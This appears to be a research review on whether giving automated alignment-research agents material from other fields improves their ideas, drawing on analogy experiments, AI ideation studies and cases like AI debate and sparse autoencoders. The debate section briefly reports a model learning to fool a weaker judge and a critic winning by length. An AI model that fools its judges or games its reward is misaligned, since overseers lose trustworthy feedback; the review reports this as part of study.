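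The fortress story also narrowed people's thinking. Those given the story proposed 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for those without it. Among people without the story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those with it. An analogy that works well can therefore make a group's answers more alike. Giving nine agents the same good source might likewise improve their ideas but reduce their variety, so a team that wanted both quality and variety would need to give each agent a different source.

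Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the fortress story without a hint. Participants memorised three stories, including that one, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, three found it, and probably only one of them had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the people without the hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't see that it was relevant.

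These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. According to Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it with one, and a further 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

It is less clear when people should see the source. Gick and Holyoak let some participants struggle with the problem for ten minutes before they read the story. This did not help them notice the connection. Without a hint, 35% found the solution, compared with 41% of those who read the story first. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem spontaneously used a relevant cue they saw later. Researchers could give an alignment agent outside material at the start or wait until its scores stop rising.

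An analogy can also lead people to a wrong answer. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave people the general's problem without its solution. Many suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another, and 42% of these people went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That relation carries over perfectly well, but the solution fails, because the healthy tissue still suffers as much as the tumour. (Participants were supposed to write down every idea, so some may not have believed in this one.)

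### The dispute over distance

Gick and Holyoak wrote their story to fit the problem. Someone looking for inspiration doesn't know in advance which source will fit, so they have to choose by something easier to judge, such as how far the source is from the problem. Design researchers have argued for decades about whether distant sources are better.

*The Influence and Value of Analogical Thinking During New Product Ideation* (Dahl and Moreau, 2002) supports the use of distant analogies. A summary of the work for product developers recommends using many analogies and, if designers must see examples, avoiding closely related ones. Chan and colleagues call it the only correlational study with enough participants (119) and a reasonable range of distances. Because the evidence is correlational, it doesn't show whether distant analogies make people more original or original people think of more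 distant analogies.

Chan himself had found some support for using distant sources in a 2011 experiment that assigned sources to participants. The 153 engineering students had half an hour to design a cheap, portable device that generates electricity from human motion. After ten minutes, most of them received two patents. Some got near ones, such as a generator driven by ocean waves, and others got distant ones, such as the escapement of a pendulum clock or a floor that isolates a building from earthquakes.

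Students given distant patents produced concepts that were 0.56 standard deviations more novel than those of students given near patents, but they produced about one fewer. Neither group differed significantly from students who got no patents. Only distant patents that were also unfamiliar to most students improved on having none, by 1.14 standard deviations. Neither the average quality of the concepts nor the quality of each student's best one changed. Quality varied more, which should produce a better best concept given enough concepts, but each student had only about seven to choose from.

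Other experiments contradict one another. In their review, Chan and colleagues cite one in which distant sources lowered both novelty and quality, and another in which distance made no difference to novelty but near sources reduced the variety of ideas. Most of the experiments had no more than 12 people in each condition, and the results of the four larger ones were evenly split. Many lasted an hour or less, which may be too short for someone to make sense of an unfamiliar field.

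Chan and colleagues therefore studied OpenIDEO, a website where volunteers and professionals spend weeks on social problems such as electronic waste. Contributors post inspirations and then concepts, citing the inspirations they built on. A panel of experts shortlists the most promising concepts based on their novelty and likely impact. The study covers 12 challenges, in which the panel shortlisted 110 of 707 concepts (16%).

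Chan and colleagues measured distance with a topic model, which represents each text as a mixture of topics inferred from words that occur together. They compared each inspiration's mixture with the challenge's. On a sample of inspirations, the resulting similarities had a correlation of 0.51 with the average human judgement, slightly higher than the agreement between any two human raters.

Concepts built on distant sources were less likely to be shortlisted. When a concept's most distant source was one standard deviation further from the challenge, its log-odds of being shortlisted were 0.33 lower, which would reduce a typical concept's chance from 16% to about 12%. The drop was slightly larger, at 0.40, for the average distance of all a concept's sources. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.60), but the direction was the same in all 12 challenges. Concepts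 with very distant sources did about as well as concepts that cited no sources.

This study is correlational too. Contributors who cited distant sources may have differed from the rest, although the analysis adjusts for differences between authors and for the number of comments each concept received. The distant sources were also closer to the problem than randomly chosen ones would be. A typical distant source for the electronic waste challenge was an observation about how people become emotionally attached to objects, which is easy to connect to electronic waste.

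Chan and colleagues suggest that distant sources are hard to use because a designer has to understand an unfamiliar field well enough to tell a deep similarity from a shallow one. An expert in that field would already have this understanding, which might explain why outsiders win prize contests. If Chan and colleagues are right, a language model, which knows something about most fields, should also find distant sources easier to use than a design student does.

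### Random sources for people and for models

The University of Pittsburgh's release on the OpenIDEO study, *Where'd You Get That Great Idea?*, advises people who are short of ideas against just talking to random people. Liu and colleagues tested something close to that approach by assigning sources at random.

In one experiment, 140 people had to invent one new feature for each of ten everyday products, including a backpack, a car, a refrigerator and a chef's knife. Half the people got a source with each product, from a list of 26 that included an octopus, a cactus, a hospital, a tornado and a pickle. They had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a feature. The other half got no source, and instead named an unmet need of the product's users and proposed a way to meet it.

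Seven models did both tasks: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, o3 and Qwen2.5 72B. o3 then rewrote all 2,800 ideas as plain descriptions of one or two sentences that left out the source, so that style would not reveal who wrote them. About 1,000 members of the public rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, utility and whether they were worth investing in, with about ten raters per idea.

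A source raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, which was still lower than most of the models and well below o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 3.83 and 3.76 with a source. Sources did not help the seven models overall. The abstract reports no significant effect, but the regression coefficients imply a drop of about 0.12 points, which stopped being significant only when Liu and colleagues left out the closest 20% of the pairs.

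The effect depended on how far the source was from the product. Liu and colleagues estimated this distance by comparing embeddings of sentences from the two Wikipedia articles.

| Who had the ideas | Pairs included | Change in originality with a source |
|---|---|---|
| People | All | +0.36 |
| All seven models | All | about −0.12 |
| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All | +0.02 |
| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Most distant half | +0.12 |
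| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Most distant tenth | +0.24 |

The last two rows are an encouraging sign for giving outside material to a capable model, but I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

The most distant tenth contains ten pairs, or about 20 ideas from the two models. Liu and colleagues tried several cut-offs, so p-values of 0.029 and 0.024 are weak evidence. They also chose o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 because these two scored highest with a source, and choosing models by the score being tested tends to exaggerate the benefit.

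The trend has better support. Across all seven models, more distant pairs led to more original ideas, and the slope was steeper for models (0.18) than for people (0.10). Given a car and an octopus, one person imagined a car that climbs and swims on eight tentacles, and o3 proposed a skin of tiny suction pads for parking on steep walls. A closer pair, a sneaker and a sofa, mostly led to ideas for more cushioning.

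Comparing near and distant sources is also a fairer test than comparing a source with none. The prompt without a source asked about users' needs, which keeps attention on ordinary uses of the product. Some of the gain people showed with a source may come from not having to think about needs. Near and distant sources came with the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference in their effects.

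Across all the ideas, the more original ones tended to be less feasible (a correlation of −0.74). Originality had almost no correlation with utility (−0.08), and raters' willingness to invest correlated much more strongly with utility (0.71) than with originality (0.23). Some ideas may have seemed original only because they were absurd, since one of the top-rated ideas was a phone that produces enough wind to blow a person away.

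This trade-off may partly explain why studies disagree about distant sources. If a distant source makes an idea more novel but less workable, distant sources will do better in studies that score novelty, and near ones will do better with OpenIDEO's judges, who also cared about impact. The trade-off can't explain the experiments in which distant sources didn't even make ideas more novel.

People and models also took different things from the same source. Liu scored all 1,400 ideas that used a source on a scale from 1 (only surface features carried over) to 5 (only structure carried over). Human ideas clustered near the surface end and model ideas near the structural end. Given a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Given a cactus, people proposed a backpack with thorns to deter thieves, while models proposed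 a backpack that collects water from the air. Liu co-wrote the study and was the only scorer, so the exact scores warrant some caution, but the examples make the contrast plausible.

Surface transfer seems to be why people's most original ideas were so impractical. When both were given a source, the most original tenth of human ideas matched the most original tenth of model ideas on originality but scored 0.81 points lower on utility. Each step towards structure on Liu's scale was associated with 0.21 points more utility for human ideas and 0.06 points more for model ideas. For model ideas, each step was also associated with higher originality and lower feasibility.

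A model's instructions partly determine what it carries over from a distant source. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person, and the ideas became shorter but stayed mostly structural. When told to answer like an artist who attends to appearances, the models proposed green pickle cars again. A developer who gives an alignment agent a paper on immunology could likewise ask it for the mechanism, which could make it less likely to borrow only the vocabulary.

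These results may not carry over from product ideas, such as a pickle-inspired car, to training methods. Members of the public can judge whether a backpack sounds original, but judging a training method takes an expert or an experiment. Nobody built the products to see if they worked. Each idea was also a first attempt, whereas an alignment agent revises its ideas after every score. Revision could make a far-fetched idea workable or lead the agent back to the familiar method. All seven models are also older than the agents in the 2026 trials. Newer models might get more out of distant sources, or they might reach the same ideas without them.

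### New knowledge or a reminder

A toxicologist who reads a paper on crystallography may learn something she didn't know. A language model has probably seen a great deal of crystallography in training, so the same paper may only prompt it to recall what it has learned. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt named the source in a word or two and didn't explain, for example, how a cactus collects water, so any benefit must have come from knowledge the models already had.

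A reminder can still help a lot. Gick and Holyoak's participants all knew the fortress story, and a one-sentence reminder of it raised their success from 20% to 92%. An AAR can search the web, so a lack of knowledge probably seldom holds it back. Knowing which of many fields to search is harder. Reminders could also add variety without adding knowledge, because nine copies of one model are less likely to converge on the same idea if each starts from a different field.

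The two explanations lead to different predictions. If outside material works as a reminder, the name of a field should help nearly as much as many papers from it, with far less text to process. If it works by adding knowledge, it should help most when the model could not have seen it in training, for example because it was published later. An experimenter could compare agents given only the name of a field, agents given a well-known paper from it, and agents given a new paper from it.

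Such an experiment should also vary whether the agents are told to use the material. Liu and colleagues told the models to build on the source, which is a stronger hint than Gick and Holyoak gave. Without a hint, most people in Gick and Holyoak's study ignored a story that contained the answer. An agent might likewise ignore a paper added to its reading list.

### Searching for connections at random

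If models contain information they haven't connected, one remedy is to have them search for connections all the time. In a 2025 essay, *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a loop that does this in the background. A program picks two concepts at random from a database and prompts a model for a non-obvious link between them, such as a similar problem in two domains. A second prompt has a model rate the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the database, where they can combine with other concepts.

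Gwern began by asking why language models had not made a major breakthrough. That premise is out of date, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The essay reports no experiment, though some systems for generating research ideas use random seed ideas in a similar way.

The main drawback is cost, because nearly all pairs of concepts are useless. Gwern guesses that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and doubts that restricting it to relevant concepts would help, since the most remote connections may be the valuable ones. An alignment team could cut the cost greatly by pairing each concept with one particular alignment problem. For a database of 10,000 concepts, that would mean 10,000 pairs instead of about 50 million.

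The loop also needs a good critic. Suppose that ten of those 10,000 pairs would lead to a better training method, and that the critic accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It would pass nine good ideas and about 500 bad ones. On an outcome-gradable problem, it would be feasible to test them all. At half an hour each, the tests would take about 250 hours on one graphics processor, slightly more than five agents can do in 48 hours. If the critic accepted half of the bad ideas, the tests would take about 2,500 hours. On a fuzzy problem, nobody could run the tests, and even with the better critic, a person reading the accepted ideas would find about 55 bad ones for every good one.

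## What alignment research has taken from other fields

Human alignment researchers have borrowed from other fields for years. Unlike participants in experiments on analogy, they chose their own sources and had a long time to develop the ideas. Four of the better-known cases show how much work it takes to turn a borrowed idea into a usable alignment method.

### Debate and complexity theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents argue about a question in short turns, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

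Irving and colleagues supported it with complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm $H$. Alone, it can answer only questions $q$ that it can compute directly. If one agent supplies an argument $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, and if a second agent can object with $y$, questions of the form

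$$\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$$

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. After about 40 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

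The proof uses a textbook theorem. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" because real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes. They say they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier alignment proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. The idea therefore came from alignment researchers who knew some complexity theory, though they may not have known the closest earlier work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the study of competing provers to papers from 1981 and 1997, and the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues cites neither.

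In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that arises because real debaters have limited abilities. In this obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is too well hidden for an equally capable opponent to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adapted a newer kind of interactive proof to debaters with limited computing power, but the result covered fewer problems.

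*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) borrowed another concept from complexity theory, a measure of how easily small errors change an answer. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, misrepresenting just one could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's new rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence.

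Specialists in interactive proofs have also begun to question whether debate needs two agents. The classic theorem for a single prover assumes that every step of the computation is written out, which is impossible when some steps are human judgements. Adding a second debater avoids this problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover is enough if the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong.

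Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model learned to fool the judge when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its word count.

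*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

It isn't clear how much the complexity theory contributes to debate's benefits. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one critique gave most of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique reaches only the second level of a hierarchy whose power comes from long debates. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could compensate for a weaker judge, so longer debates may matter more when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

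### Contracts that cannot cover everything

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what an employee earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, for similar reasons, developers can't write a complete reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, so the team included an expert from the source field.

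Some results from economics apply to alignment. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the tasks an employer can measure may draw effort away from those it can't. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on test scores. Likewise, if the designers of a self-driving car want it to cooperate with other drivers, which is harder to reward than speed, they may have to weaken its reward for speed.

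The comparison also suggests that AI systems lack the laws and customs that fill gaps in human contracts. A person whose contract mentions only moving boxes will still walk around a vase, but a robot whose reward counts only boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need norms from outside the reward function. They acknowledge that employees have their own interests while developers choose an AI system's goals, but argue that a conflict still arises once the stated reward differs from what the developer wants.

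Researchers have used the idea more to describe the problem than as a method. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Hadfield co-wrote, calls the idea's implications for language models "underexplored" and leaves the technical details to later work. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as "mostly a conceptual framework" and formulates an optimisation problem instead. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to reward hacking. The 2018 paper proposes no training method, so an automated loop like those in the 2026 trials could not have scored it.

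### Two mathematical tools in interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) addressed this with sparse dictionary learning, citing work by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field from 1997. The method describes a list of neuron activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries $g_j$ from a large dictionary,

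$$x \approx \sum_j a_j g_j$$

where most of the $a_j$ are zero. A small network, the sparse autoencoder, learns the dictionary by reconstructing the activations under a penalty that keeps the $a_j$ small. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept.

The equation carried over unchanged but was applied to different objects, much as structure-mapping theory describes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 paper on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that the method originally modelled biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. In interpretability, a model's neurons supply the data and the factors are concepts. The two fields were also closer than they appear, because machine-learning researchers had used sparse autoencoders since the 2000s.

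Researchers still disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. The bibliography of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists a 2025 paper titled "Are sparse autoencoders useful?" and a 2026 paper titled "Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". The title of a different 2025 paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states a serious problem. If a network with random weights can score as well as a trained one, a good score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the network learned. An AAR that relied on such a score could easily mistake a failed borrowing for a success.

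Singular learning theory came from further away. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to analyse statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and standard statistical formulas fail for them. With $n$ training examples, the theory scores each region of parameter settings by approximately

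$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution there. A Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest $F$. Because $nL$ grows faster than $\ln n$, it may start with a simple solution and later switch to a more accurate but more complex one. If the complex solution lowers $L$ by 0.01 and raises $\lambda$ by 10, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples.

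Researchers hope to use such switches, or phase transitions, to detect when a model acquires a new ability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says this work grew out of the interpretability community, so insiders again seem to have made the link. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an early use of the learning coefficient to identify stages in a transformer's training. By November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) had extended the approach to much larger models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the growth of abilities can be described as phase transitions. One reason for doubt is that the theory describes Bayesian learners, while developers train neural networks by gradient descent.

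In all four cases, much of the work after researchers found the connection dealt with places where the source didn't fit. Eight years passed between the debate proposal and Kenton and colleagues' training result, which they call the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. An AAR that gives each method half an hour of training might well have abandoned debate when the critic began to win by writing at length.

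### Programmes that recruit outsiders

Some organisations have tried to produce new approaches deliberately. Refine, an incubator run by the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022, wanted researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a retrospective by the organiser, reports that none of the five participants had produced one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had moved into field-building, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. The participants did publish about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

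Refine's organiser blames recruitment first. The programme advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites, where many alignment researchers already gather, so it had little chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser also says that selection could have put more weight on independence, and that the programme should have begun with exercises on the alignment problem and a tour of existing work. Refine was a poor test of whether outsiders help, because it recruited few real outsiders and only five people in total. Even if 45% of such participants could develop a radically new agenda, about 5% of five-person groups would contain no one who could.

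The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship recruited from a wider range of fields. Its parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship has kept its name. In 2022 it paired 20 fellows with alignment researchers for 12 weeks. About five were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology.

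PIBBSS judged that between six and ten of the fellows made interesting progress, on subjects such as how brains shape their own rewards. The organisers were less happy with how little the fellows wrote up, and attributed this partly to academic incentives to aim for full papers. Connecting the fellows' ideas to alignment methods for current AI systems was also difficult, because it required new concepts and more knowledge of machine learning than many fellows had. This would probably be easier for an AAR, which already has the machine learning knowledge.

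The organisers, Nora and Dusan, thought the 18 fellows of 2023 produced better research. Those fellows had about three more years of research experience on average and had to submit regular reports. One fellow used his research on army ants to study what groups of AI agents might do that single agents can't, and another published a proposal to use tort law against catastrophic AI risks. Guillaume Corlouer tested singular learning theory on very small models trained by gradient descent. The theory's predictions held when training moved into a singular region, but seemed to conflict with the results when training got stuck in one. Another fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability.

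The fellowship has continued, and PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni in 2026. Government funders have adopted a similar idea on a larger scale. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces grants to projects in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, chosen from more than 800 applications. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI control. The same programme supported Chen, Kalai and Xi. These specialists keep using the methods of their own fields, which the evidence on scientific careers suggests is better than starting again in a new one.

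### Failures that nobody records

Successful borrowings show that ideas can move between fields, but not how often attempts succeed. A researcher who spends a week on an analogy with thermodynamics and gives up is unlikely to publish anything about it. Four successes would be a 40% success rate in ten attempts and a 0.4% rate in a thousand, and the published record could look the same either way.

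PIBBSS comes closest to a total, with six to ten successes among 20 fellows. But the organisers judged success themselves and had no similar group of machine-learning researchers for comparison. PIBBSS also chose not to publish an evaluation of each 2022 project, partly because incomplete results were hard to assess. As a result, outsiders can't tell which borrowings failed, or why.

Automated research could make these failures much easier to count. If developers gave agents outside material and had them note in their memory files which methods drew on it, the files would include failed borrowings as well as successful ones.

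## How alike language models' research ideas are, and why

Material from other fields could help most if agents' ideas are too alike without it. Researchers have measured how alike language models' ideas are on ordinary research topics and creativity tests, but seldom on alignment problems. They have also proposed several causes of the similarity, some of which outside material could counteract better than others.

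### Ideas that seem novel one at a time

In 2024, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were which. On average, the reviewers gave the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84.

The researchers probably had better ideas than the ones they submitted. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent submitted the highest-ranked of the 4,000 ideas it had generated on each topic. (When experts later carried out ideas of both kinds, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.)

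About 95% of the agent's ideas on each topic counted as duplicates of earlier ones, even though each prompt listed the earlier ideas' titles with an instruction to avoid them. Each prompt also contained ten papers picked at random from the most relevant ones the agent had found, so the model repeated itself even when given different papers. The novelty scores could not reveal this repetition because each reviewer read only two to seven ideas.

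The 95% figure may be too high, though, because late ideas had thousands of chances to cross the similarity threshold by accident. If two different ideas have a probability $p$ of doing so, and these accidents are independent, the expected number of survivors among $n$ different ideas is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (1-p)^i = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

With $p$ at 0.5% and $n$ at 4,000, this gives 200, the number Si and colleagues found. Accidental matches are unlikely to be independent, and Si and colleagues looked at examples before setting the threshold, so many of the duplicates are probably real. But we can't tell from the count alone whether the model had 200 ideas or many more that were loosely similar.

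### Ideas across 155 research areas

Tang and Yang ran a much larger test, covering 155 research areas in 12 fields from medicine to sociology. They gave agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new idea. After removing failed runs, they had 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five models. The frameworks ranged in complexity from a single prompt to Co-Scientist, in which several agents proposed competing hypotheses and ranked them in a tournament. Every framework's prompts included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's request was for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

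| | Breadth | Distance from the starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no literature search | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Breadth is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. The AI ideas were about 10% narrower than the human papers, a consistent but modest difference. Overall, the AI ideas were as broad as a set split into about 2.2 equal groups that had nothing in common with each other, compared with about 2.5 groups for the human papers.

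Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from its starting papers but were the least varied. Both results may be due to its prompt, which required the agents to specify machine learning models and datasets, whatever the field. Turning an idea about forest governance or parasites into a machine learning experiment would move it away from the literature and make it more like the other ideas.

Using several models made the ideas only slightly more varied. Two ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with about 0.55 for two from the same model, so mixing models closed less than half of the gap with human papers. Mixing frameworks had about the same effect. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas were not narrower than the papers, although they were still closer to their starting papers.

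Four of the five models were small open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, far weaker than the agents in the 2026 alignment trials. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with it, all on starting papers from 2022. The result is weak evidence that stronger models are narrower, but it gives no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

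About 90% of the ideas included a method that none of the five starting papers had used, but only 10.5% had a new research question. The shortage of new questions matters less for AARs, which receive a fixed problem and need new methods for it. However, a method that none of the five papers used can still be standard in the field.

Tang and Yang also tried to estimate the value of the ideas. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's papers, compared with 36.5% for later human papers. The AI ideas also resembled papers with fewer citations, but this is a poor guide to their value, because among human papers, a paper's citations correlated at only about 0.16 with those of similar papers.

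The comparison of distances is not entirely fair to the agents, because part of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. A later human paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while each agent's prompt contained all five. It would be fairer to ask people to read the same five papers and propose an idea.

### A habit of combining things

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that humans and models propose in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and had a model identify four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each paper. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed their own ideas. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories of research gap and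 seven categories of method.

The models proposed connecting existing work more often than human researchers did. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of ideas addressed a supposed gap in the connections between literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% used a method that combined existing approaches, compared with 5% of the human ideas. The effective number of kinds of gap, calculated from entropy, was 6.1 for the human papers and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models.

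Chen, Zhao and Cohan also summarized each human idea and each idea from two of the models in one sentence. The main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the AI ideas and 2% of the human ones. Of the human ideas, 9.1% replaced a component of an existing method, compared with 0.9% of the AI ideas.

Poor idea quality doesn't fully explain this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than those in the human papers, but at least 47% of Claude's ideas were about missing connections. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of such ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

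Some of the difference probably comes from how Chen, Zhao and Cohan set up the comparison. They prompted the models to find gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect them, although other prompts gave similar results. They also extracted each human idea by asking how its paper departed from earlier work, which may highlight what the paper replaced more than what it combined.

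If language models do tend to integrate whatever they read, that is a problem for cross-domain exposure. An agent given alignment papers and a paper on immunology will probably propose combining the two. Nine agents with papers from nine fields could then produce ideas that differ in vocabulary but all add something to a standard method. A developer could instead ask each agent which part of the standard method a mechanism from the other field should replace.

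Both studies also compare raw AI ideas with published papers. Researchers drop ideas that someone else has already had, and reviewers reject papers that add too little to earlier ones, so published papers are probably more varied than the ideas researchers start with. The papers also come from many different people, and a single researcher who had to produce hundreds of ideas would repeat themselves too. The studies therefore don't show that models are narrower than people at the same stage of research. Duplicated work is still wasteful for an alignment team, even if people would have duplicated it too.

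### Different models, similar answers

Tang and Yang's results and two studies of creative tasks suggest that running each agent on a different company's model would add little variety.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models from 2024 or earlier. The main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. Individually, these models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much more similar to one another than the people's answers were.

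| Average distance between answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Similar phrasing may explain only part of why models' answers seem alike. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the gap in variety between models and people shrank by about half. Some participants could have used AI themselves, but their answers were about as varied as those of people who took the tests in person before chatbots were common.

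In a separate comparison, answers from five versions of Meta's Llama differed almost as much (0.441) as answers from different developers' models (0.445). The sample was small, and Wenger and Kenett think a few unusual answers inflated the Llama figure. Still, they found no sign of a large benefit from using several companies' models.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Asking for bold answers and promising $200 for the best score raised the distance between models' answers from 0.459 to 0.576. But asking for "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" answers also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain from any new prompt may be unrelated to its content.

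*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

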